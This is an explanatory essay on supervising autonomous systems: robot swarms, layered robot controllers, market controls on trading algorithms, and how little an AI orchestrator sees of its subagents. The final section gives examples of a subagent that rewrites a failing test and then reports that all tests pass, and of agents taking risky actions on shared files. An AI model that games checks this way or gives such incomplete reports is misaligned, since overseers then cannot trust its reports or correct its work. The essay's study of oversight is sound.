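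Kolling and colleagues distinguish four kinds of command. The operator can select a behaviour for the swarm, such as spreading out or gathering in one place. Changing a parameter, such as the distance robots keep from each other, affects the swarm less directly, and hardly anyone has tested this with human operators. The operator can also change the environment, often only virtually, by placing a beacon that influences every robot nearby. Finally, the operator can steer one or a few leaders, whose influence spreads to the other robots.

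Some of these methods are easier to use than others. In a foraging task (finding and collecting objects), untrained operators did better by selecting behaviours than by placing beacons, although both methods offered the same behaviours. In a small study where swarms searched for radiation sources, those with a human-controlled leader did significantly better than a fully autonomous swarm. But an operator who steers a leader continuously needs a fast connection and has to anticipate how the rest of the swarm will respond.

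Predicting how a swarm will respond is difficult because no single robot's program specifies the behaviour of the whole group. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose whether a simulated swarm should disperse or gather to cover as much ground as possible. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 percent. People can evidently learn to predict a swarm, but they still made mistakes after practice, even with only two options.

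The operator may also receive little information about individual robots, because swarms often have limited bandwidth. In another foraging experiment, operators who saw only the estimated centre of the swarm and its average heading did as well as operators who saw the position of every robot. This summary was enough for steering, but it would be much less useful for catching a single faulty robot. If one robot in a swarm of 100 strays 50 metres, the centre moves by only half a metre, so the operator might see nothing unusual even if the stray robot has flown over a crowd.

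### Corrections that come too early

A swarm may also need time to settle before the operator gives it another order. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for this effect. Neglect time assumes that a single robot gets worse without attention, whereas a swarm may do better for a while if the operator leaves it alone.

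Walker and colleagues studied people who directed a swarm to find targets, with and without communication delays. According to Kolling and colleagues, those who gave frequent orders performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust before giving another order. Walker and colleagues also found two different strategies that worked equally well, so waiting as long as possible is not necessarily best. Frequent orders can break up a flock. If the operator changes its direction again before the robots have regained their formation, some may lose contact with the rest.

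*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines neglect benevolence and examines how to calculate the best time to give an order. Kolling and colleagues report that the paper proves the effect exists in linear time-invariant systems, which are models whose rules of motion stay the same over time, and provides an algorithm for finding the best time.

A one-dimensional example shows how waiting can help. Suppose a group of robots moves along a line towards a target $g$ at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If it starts at $x_0$, its position after $t$ seconds is

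$$x(t) = g + (x_0 - g)\,e^{-t/10}.$$

The swarm is at the 100-metre mark, heading for zero, when the operator decides that it should stop within a metre of the 20-metre mark. If the operator sends the new order at once, the swarm takes 44 seconds to get there. If the operator waits 16 seconds, the old order has already brought the swarm to within about a metre of the new target, and the new order only has to keep it there. The swarm gets there faster under the old order because the old target is further away. If the operator waits until the swarm is within a metre of zero, the whole manoeuvre takes 75 seconds. The best moment to send the new order depends on how the swarm moves, and an operator who does not know how it moves can easily miss that moment.

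In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to approximate the best time to switch a swarm from one formation to another. They did better with displays that showed the values the robots were trying to agree on.

Neglect benevolence sets a minimum time between corrections, while errors that multiply set a maximum. If the swarm takes longer to settle than an error takes to become uncontrollable, no interval satisfies both limits. The operator then has to change how the robots behave or, if halting is safe, stop them.

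### The OFFSET field trials

The best-known test of one person supervising a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied two swarm commanders during the programme's final field exercise in November 2021, in a mock town for urban combat training at Fort Campbell.

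The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and the robots' reported positions, but could not see the robots directly. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases. The commander started the phases and added orders, such as to survey a building. If the commander did not name particular vehicles, software chose suitable ones nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and the aircraft returned to the launch area on their own when their batteries ran low. In an Oregon State University press release, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

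On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real ground and air vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander controlled in the same way. The researchers estimated workload every five seconds. They fed measurements of heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise into neural networks and combined the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent reached that level, or about half an hour out of 17. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying the estimates often crossed the threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

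The overload figure is less certain than the number of estimates suggests. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they did not measure visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job. Instead, they used an average from a model of a different supervision task. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and they replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. The commanders' own ratings are at least consistent with the figure. Their average ratings of overall workload ranged from 22 to 37 out of 100 in the shifts from 11 to 14 November.

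The two commanders were not typical users, since both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. They jointly commanded the largest swarm, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, but the researchers recorded no workload data for that shift. Even when one person commanded the swarm, other team members changed batteries, watched for safety problems and walked through the launch area to reactivate aircraft that the exercise had put out of action.

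The trials are good evidence that a trained person can direct a swarm of about 100 robots without being overloaded most of the time, but much weaker evidence that this person would notice a robot doing something wrong. Cummings and Mitchell's operators were idle while they overlooked problems, so a low workload can be a sign of poor supervision as well as of good automation. Planting faults in a few robots, much as Reid and colleagues suggest planting errors in work for review, would directly test whether the supervisor notices them.

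### Robots with a slow and a fast controller

Some robots contain a similar hierarchy, in which a slow model sets goals for a fast one. Figure AI's Helix uses two models to control a humanoid robot's upper body, including individual fingers. System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. System 1, a model with 80 million parameters, sends movement commands 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 for every update from System 2. These rates come from notes in the Alex Knowledge Base on the company's technical description.

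According to Coinlive, System 1, the fast model, receives the same kinds of images and readings of the robot's state as System 2 but processes them more often. It also receives a vector, a list of numbers in which System 2 encodes the task. If an object moves slightly in the robot's hand, System 1 can adjust the grip while System 2 is still processing an earlier image.

The newer version has a third layer, System 0. *Figure AI's Introducing Helix 02* describes it as a controller that replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code and that the company trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. *Alex Knowledge Base's Introducing Helix 02* gives System 0's rate as 1,000 commands a second, while System 1 still runs at 200. If System 2, the top layer, has also kept its original rate, System 0 issues between 111 and 143 commands for each System 2 update.

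System 2 updates every 111 to 143 milliseconds, so it can correct a mistake that lasts for several updates, such as reaching for the wrong object, but not one that begins and ends between two updates. A glass that slips out of the robot's hand falls 6 to 10 centimetres in one such interval. The real delay is longer, because System 2 also needs time to process the image and System 1 needs time to act on the new goal.

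Some limits would remain even with more frequent updates. System 2 can change the goal for the next movement, but it cannot undo a movement that has already knocked something over. If System 1 has learned a task badly, sending the same goal again will not help, and the engineers would have to retrain it. The two models also depend on the same cameras, so when something blocks the view, the slow model has no independent view to use in correcting the fast one.

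## How do markets restrain trading programs that no person can follow?

Markets restrain trading programs with numerical limits that computers enforce. People set the limits in advance and deal with the exceptions. An order must pass its firm's checks and then the exchange's limits on message rates and prices. If prices move too far, the exchange pauses trading in one security or in the whole market. The firm can also cancel all its pending orders, and it later compares its records with the exchange's. Regulators added or tightened several of these controls after expensive failures.

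### The firm's own limits

In November 2010, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders, including those from customers who trade through that access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers' controls to block any order that has a price or size outside set limits, looks like a duplicate, or would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The credit and capital thresholds matter because a faulty program can send many orders that each look ordinary but together exceed what the customer or firm can cover.

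The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, is more detailed, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU. It requires these checks before an order leaves the firm:

- a price collar, which blocks orders priced outside a set range
- a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order
- a maximum number of messages, which include changes and cancellations as well as new orders
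- a cap on how many times a strategy may run before the system switches it off

Once a strategy reaches its cap, it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If they are slow to respond, the firm loses trading time but does not add to its exposure. Before firms deploy a new algorithm, the European Commission also requires them to cap the number of securities it may trade, the number of exchanges it may use, the size of its positions, and the number and value of its orders.

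Under the same regulation, a firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it, so a trader cannot bypass the limit alone.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had checks at several points in its systems but not where orders left the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the result, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

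Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. An old SMARS function called Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

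On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

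The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would not have caught the problem. Knight had a price limit, but it allowed prices up to 9.5 percent away from the market and did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

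At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm could not match to a customer's order. But the monitoring program did not display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when volume was high. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

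The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. If the growth was steady, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router within a second, and one at $100 million would have stopped it within a minute. On the same assumption, a person who disconnected the router after 90 seconds would have kept the loss to about $15 million. The growth probably wasn't steady, since the attempted repair sped it up, but an automatic block would still have reduced the loss unless these estimates are wrong by a very large factor.

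The SEC also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router, SMARS, with those entering it. Part of Knight's order system had detected that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2022

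Citigroup's London trading firm had more working controls than Knight, but several of them required only the trader's confirmation. On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

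The trader then checked the value in another field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

The order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large UK financial firms, counted 711 alerts in its *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them hard. All 711 appeared in a single pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override every soft alert without scrolling down. People who see many such prompts can easily get into the habit of dismissing them, but even a first-time user of this pop-up could leave 693 alerts unread.

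The one soft warning about the total value should have shown the value of the whole basket, but because data was missing, it showed only a message that the system could not find the figure. A final confirmation box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The basket then went to CitiSmart, a system that splits large orders into small ones and spreads them over the day. The table shows what happened to all 349 orders in the basket, with rounded values.

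| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Dismissible warnings cancelled them | 0 | $0 |
| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained active until the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the basket, and it lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close.

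The hard blocks worked, but Citigroup had applied them to each order separately instead of to the whole basket. The limit was $2 billion or 200 million shares per order, so an order for $1.9 billion could pass. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, which stood at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. It would hardly have hindered the trader, because the intended basket was less than 2 percent of the limit, while the mistaken one was 111 times the limit.

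Another control had become too loose. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order began. Staff raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. At 15 percent, CitiSmart suspended eight orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5 percent four days after the incident and soon added the basket limit in London.

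The people monitoring the trades reacted no faster than the trader. The team that normally watched CitiSmart was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which all arrived within about six seconds. While the market fell, the covering team phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why. According to the PRA, a second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

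The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, more than ten minutes after the first sales, because a risk display showed a large negative position where there should have been a positive one. Cancelling the basket then took about three and a half minutes and several attempts. At an average of $100 million a minute, sales during that delay came to roughly $350 million.

### The exchange's throttles, bands and halts

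Exchanges cannot know what a trader meant to do, so their controls respond to the rate of messages and the movement of prices. One such control is a throttle, which limits the rate of incoming orders. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the UK version of the rules for trading venues, an exchange must publish its throttling policy but may keep the exact number of orders per second secret. It may also keep the settings of its volatility controls secret, which makes it harder for traders to plan around them.

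US exchanges apply published price limits to shares. For most large companies, a price band allows trades only within 5 percent of the average price over the previous five minutes, which immediately blocks a single absurd price. The bands are wider for smaller companies and near the close. If a price movement persists and the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses on every US exchange for five minutes.

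The largest circuit breaker covers the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, all US share trading halts for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall halts trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends it for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

Traders could get around a halt in shares by selling stock index futures, which are contracts on the index's later value, so the limits on futures follow the stock market's. According to CME Group's *U.S.-Based Equity Index Futures Price Limits*, the exchange rejects offers below the current limit and reopens after a halt in coordination with the stock market. Overnight, when US stock exchanges are closed, the futures have their own limits. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a hard limit of 7 percent in either direction and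 a two-minute pause if the price moves more than 3.5 percent within an hour.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Much of this system dates from the crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares and futures plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debt. That afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500, worth more than $4 billion. Chilton (2010) was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures. In *Crash Cart*, he attributed the crash to several causes, including the bad news from Europe and a growing shortage of buyers as well as the sale.

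The program was designed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This was dangerous in a falling market because volume rises when frightened investors sell and when fast programs pass the same contracts back and forth. As a result, the program sold faster as conditions got worse.

*The Flash Crash*, a paper in the *Journal of Finance*, quotes the official findings on the next few minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, the waiting orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. Traders had sold about 1,100 contracts in the half second before that. The last part of the fall took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One stop order can push the price down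 far enough to trigger others.

At 2:45:28 a mechanism called Stop Logic, which is meant to keep stop orders from triggering one another, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). New buy orders could therefore accumulate without sellers using them up, and stop orders could not push the price any lower.

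Selling pressure eased after the pause, buyers returned and the price began to rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The large sell program, which had contributed so much to the fall, kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The market therefore recovered without anyone stopping the program.

The official report, reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), concluded that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. A person could hardly have worked out the cause in five seconds, so most of the immediate benefit probably came from other programs and new buy orders.

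The pause covered only futures. According to the CME Group, shares kept falling on some exchanges while futures were recovering and the New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading. Some shares traded for a cent because the only orders left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers (firms that offer to both buy and sell) posted because they were required to quote prices. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below those before the crash.

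Soon after, the exchanges introduced pauses in individual stocks across all US markets, which the price bands later replaced. Members of a joint committee of the two US regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that they worried it would be too short after major news.

### Do halts calm prices?

The 2010 pause suggests that a halt can stop a run of automatic selling, but a price that had fallen so far in seconds might have recovered anyway. The exchange's representative credited the pause, according to minutes of the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2010), but the exchange had a reason to credit its own mechanism.

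To measure the effect of trading pauses, it's better to compare paused stocks with stocks that moved just as sharply before the pauses existed. Comparing prices before and after a pause is not a good test, because pauses begin only after extreme movements. On Nasdaq, the better comparison suggests that a pause helps traders find a new price, but that for some time afterwards prices fluctuate more and trading costs are higher than they would have been without it.

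The prospect of a halt can also cause selling. Anyone who may need to sell has a reason to do it before trading stops, and that selling brings the market closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China, which introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at a 5 percent fall and closure for the day at 7 percent. On 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and reached the second threshold about a minute later. The regulator suspended the scheme that night, after four days of trading. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, so the thresholds did not cause all of the fall, but they were so close together that a seller who waited might not get another chance that day.

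Market-wide halts stopped US trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market, and it found little sign that traders had rushed to sell before the market reached the threshold. However, the group included the exchanges that run the halts, and it had only four halts within ten days to study. Still, after a 15-minute halt, the US market must fall another 6 percentage points to trigger the next one, which gives sellers less reason to panic than China's 2-point gap did.

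Halts can cause a different problem when they affect only some parts of a connected market. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly around the opening. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they can't do this reliably when they don't know what the shares are worth or can't trade them. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the index was down only about 5 percent.

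Each pause followed the rules for its own security, but together the pauses removed the prices that traders needed to value everything else. CME's representative had already asked the joint committee in June 2010 to consider how halts in individual stocks would affect indexes and funds.

In March 2020, E-mini futures could not fall more than 5 percent overnight. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* describes three occasions when the futures were stuck at that limit while a fund tracking the same index traded beyond it. Traders could no longer use the futures to tell where the market was or to protect themselves against a further fall. Optiver is a trading firm and benefits from markets staying open, but anyone could see the difference between the two prices. The overnight limit is now 7 percent.

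These cases support briefly pausing trading in related securities at the same time when automatic trading has temporarily driven away buyers. A pause is less useful when real news is pushing the price down, since sellers will still want to sell after the pause ends.

### Kill switches and later checks

A firm can stop its own program without waiting for the exchange. The European Commission requires each firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must either have access to the cancel function or always be able to reach someone who does.

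A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after half an hour, it would still have had to sell billions of dollars of shares. Stopping a program can also cause harm, for example if it has bought one security but not yet sold another to offset the risk. Firms must therefore be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind.

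RTS 6 also requires real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by a risk function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. In five seconds at its average rate, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades and built up $12 million of unwanted positions, a small fraction of what it accumulated. But the deadline applies only to the alert, and the person who receives it just has to act as soon as possible. Citigroup's alerts about large orders were almost as fast, and nobody used them to stop the orders.

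After each trade, the firm has to compare its own records with those of the exchange, in real time if the exchange supplies them in real time. This comparison can reveal a position that the firm's monitoring software has miscounted or missed. Separate surveillance software looks for market manipulation, which is often visible only as a pattern across many orders, and its alerts may wait until the next trading day.

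Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms and controls and corrects any deficiencies. It also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. However, an annual review can miss problems it doesn't examine. Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate under the US rule less than five months before the failure, but the SEC found that the reviews had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. At Citigroup, the PRA found that staff had tested each system separately but had never followed an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed the gaps between their controls.

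Recent reviews suggest that firms still find these requirements difficult. In August 2025 the UK regulator published a study of ten trading firms. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their obligations, but the regulator found weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance. The study created no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*.

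The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance for national supervisors in February 2026 that covers pre-trade controls, testing and the use of AI. It draws on a review that followed the crash in Nordic share prices on the day of Citigroup's mistake, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to cover it in their annual self-assessment. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that the guidance is not binding. Linklaters reports that ESMA is concerned, among other things, that many small changes to a model could add up to a large, untested change in its behaviour. A firm that tests only "material" changes could miss this.

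### Why markets are easier to restrain

A trading firm can measure most of what its programs do in the same units. Each order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up the firm's exposure without understanding the strategy behind it. The software team with 20 subagents has no such unit for its tool calls, and the number of calls is a poor guide to the harm they do, as in the case of the 48,000 deleted files.

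Orders also have to pass through a small number of gateways, and each order identifies the firm that sent it, so an exchange can block or pause trading without relying on the program causing the trouble. A coding agent, by contrast, may act through a command line, a cloud provider's interface and an email account within the same minute. Unless someone has routed all of these through one control point, nobody can block or pause the agent's actions the way an exchange can with trading.

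Pausing trading also does relatively little harm. Investors cannot trade for a few minutes, which can lose them money, but the shares still exist when trading resumes. All exchanges can follow the same rule, so a firm does not lose business to a less careful rival during the pause.

Finally, an exchange can cancel some trades after they are made, because it records both sides of each trade and its members have agreed to its rules. It uses this power sparingly, since the other side of a mistaken trade may already have acted on it. After Knight's failure, the exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

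## How much does a language-model orchestrator see of its subagents?

An orchestrator usually sees the instruction it wrote for a subagent and the subagent's final message, but almost none of the work in between. Unless it inspects the files or the full record itself, it often has only the subagent's account of what happened, whereas a trading firm can compare its own records with the exchange's.

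### One delegated task

Suppose the software team has to replace an outdated date-handling component, and the orchestrator gives the program's billing code to one subagent.

The orchestrator first writes an instruction for each subagent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the system behind Claude's research feature, recommends that each instruction give an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Early versions often left these out. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

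A subagent starts with a fresh context. According to *Create custom subagents*, in Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, it does not receive the earlier conversation or the files that the orchestrator has already read. Most subagents load the project's standing instructions, but some built-in ones skip them. If the reviewer mentioned an hour ago that invoices must keep their old date format, the subagent will not have that instruction unless the orchestrator repeats it. Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation but, like other subagents, returns only its result.

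The subagent reads files, edits them and runs tests in its own context, with its own tools. Anthropic states that these tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator combines the messages from all its subagents, then either delegates more work or writes its answer. The table follows the billing subagent through an imagined run.

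| What the subagent does | What the orchestrator sees |
|---|---|
| Receives the instruction | The whole instruction |
| Reads 60 files | Nothing |
| Tries one approach, gives up and tries another | Nothing |
| Edits 14 files | Nothing, unless it inspects the files |
| Runs the tests, finds that one fails, and rewrites that test | Nothing, unless it compares the old and new tests |
| Reports that the component is replaced and all tests pass | The report |

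### What a summary leaves out

Every statement in that report is true, but the report would mislead the orchestrator if the failing test had caught a real error. The orchestrator could find the rewritten test, but the report gives it no reason to look for it.

A summary can also leave out risky actions that happened to do no damage. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), by an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a session in which four subagents worked on the same program. One of them temporarily set aside all uncommitted changes in the shared directory while others were writing there. Nothing broke, so a report that covered only the result would have shown no problem, and the next subagent could have done the same thing and caused damage.

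A subagent's report may also leave out the options it discarded. If the subagent abandons the best approach because a server was briefly unavailable, and reports only on the approach it chose, the orchestrator cannot tell that the first approach is worth retrying.

Even the people who build these systems can struggle to see where errors come from. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early research agents consistently chose websites written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. When users complained that agents had missed obvious information, Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was a bad search, a poor source or a broken tool. Its engineers had to record the agents' steps in full before they could diagnose such failures. An orchestrator that reads only the answers has even less information. A confident tone tells it little about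 whether an answer is right, since Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the common faults of language models.

More layers of delegation lose more information. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, recommends that an orchestrator work through two "feature leads" that start their own specialists, so that the details never reach the orchestrator and its context stays small. But a specialist's finding then passes through three summaries before it reaches the human reviewer. If each summary kept 90 percent of the important details, the reviewer would get 73 percent. The loss is unlikely to be that even, because a mistake the specialist did not notice is missing from the first report, and later summaries cannot restore it.

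Information can also fail to pass from one subagent to another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a subagent that finds a flaw in how a program checks users' identities while another is assessing the program's overall design. The second needs to know about the flaw, but the orchestrator has to recognise this and pass the finding on. Anthropic warns that critical details often get lost after several such handoffs.

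### Why not read everything?

Delegation would lose most of its purpose if the orchestrator read everything. Suppose 20 subagents each use 100,000 tokens and return a 500-token report. The orchestrator reads 10,000 of the 2 million tokens, or 0.5%. The full records would be ten times the size of the 200,000-token context of Anthropic's 2025 lead agent, and twice the size of a million-token context.

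The extra context space that subagents provide is also a large part of why these systems perform well. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 percent better than Claude Opus 4 alone. In a separate analysis of agents searching for hard-to-find information, token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, which separate contexts make possible.

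The same account reports that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many. If those averages held on the research test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The 90.2 percent gain is therefore good evidence that using more tokens across several contexts helps, but it does not show that a team beats a single agent when both use the same number of tokens.

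Reading too much also makes the orchestrator worse at the rest of its job. In Garg's session, the orchestrator suggested checking on the subagents while they were still running. The tool it used returned one subagent's entire record, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status, and a second check did the same. All of this text stayed in the orchestrator's context. If a 50,000-token record stays there for another 40 turns, the model processes 2 million tokens of mostly irrelevant material. Providers can cache repeated text to lower the price of processing it, but the text still competes for the model's attention. Garg argues that a larger context would only let more noise build up.

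This is one incident, and Garg had no measurements to confirm the orchestrator's own assessment that the status checks were the largest source of overhead. It still shows how a supervisor that requests more information can end up with a worse view of the work.

The orchestrator can check a subagent's summary without reading everything the subagent did. It can run the tests itself, compare the old and new files, or open the full record only when something looks wrong. Claude Code allows the last of these by keeping each subagent's record in a separate file, by default for 30 days. Anthropic also suggests that subagents save their work to files and send the orchestrator a reference instead of retelling the contents, though the orchestrator then sees the details only if it opens the file. In a small example from Osmani, two subagents write reports on their parts of a program, and a third reads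 both before building on them.

An orchestrator can also review a subagent's plan quickly. In a demonstration that Osmani describes, an agent proposed a new feature and the lead agent rejected the plan because it left out a necessary database change. The lead agent caught the omission in one short review, before any code existed. But it cannot tell from an approved plan whether the subagent later followed it.

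The orchestrator needs to be told what to look for in whatever it reads. Anthropic warns that a model told only to check whether work is good will approve it without examining it carefully. For the billing subagent, a useful instruction would be to list every test that changed and explain why.

### Waiting or steering

The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 system waited for each group of subagents to finish before it continued. This "blocking" delegation is simple to coordinate, but the lead agent cannot steer the subagents while it waits, and one slow search can delay the whole system. If four subagents finish in two minutes and the fifth takes 20, the lead agent waits another 18 minutes for the last one.

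Waiting is more dangerous when a subagent has misunderstood its task. At 30 actions a minute, a subagent that runs for 20 minutes can take 600 actions before the orchestrator has a chance to notice. The orchestrator can't react until the run ends, no matter how quickly it can think.

With asynchronous delegation, the orchestrator keeps working while its subagents run, but it can't necessarily steer them. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) compares several arrangements by the tools the main agent has. The table shows what each arrangement means for supervision.

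| Arrangement | What reaches the orchestrator | Can it correct a running subagent? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking call | The result, once the subagent finishes | No |
| Background call | A notification that contains the result | No |
| Several subagents whose results it collects later | All finished results in one batch | No |
| Long-lived subagents that exchange messages with it | Each reply as it arrives | Yes |
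| A team whose members message each other | Only what members report to it | Yes, but most of their exchanges are invisible to it |

Running subagents in the background without messages saves time, but the orchestrator still cannot intervene. Messaging gives the orchestrator more control but also more to keep track of. In a team, the subagents take over much of the coordination, so the orchestrator has less to do but also sees less.

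Claude Code has moved towards asynchronous delegation. In ordinary interactive sessions, the orchestrator cannot wait for a subagent unless the user changes a setting. Anthropic says the orchestrator can send corrections during a task, and the subagent treats them as part of its instructions. These messages cannot approve an action that needs the user's permission. The orchestrator receives the result later as a notification, and if the user asks about progress before then, it can say only that the subagent is still running. Unless it opens the subagent's record, it therefore has little information on which to base its corrections.

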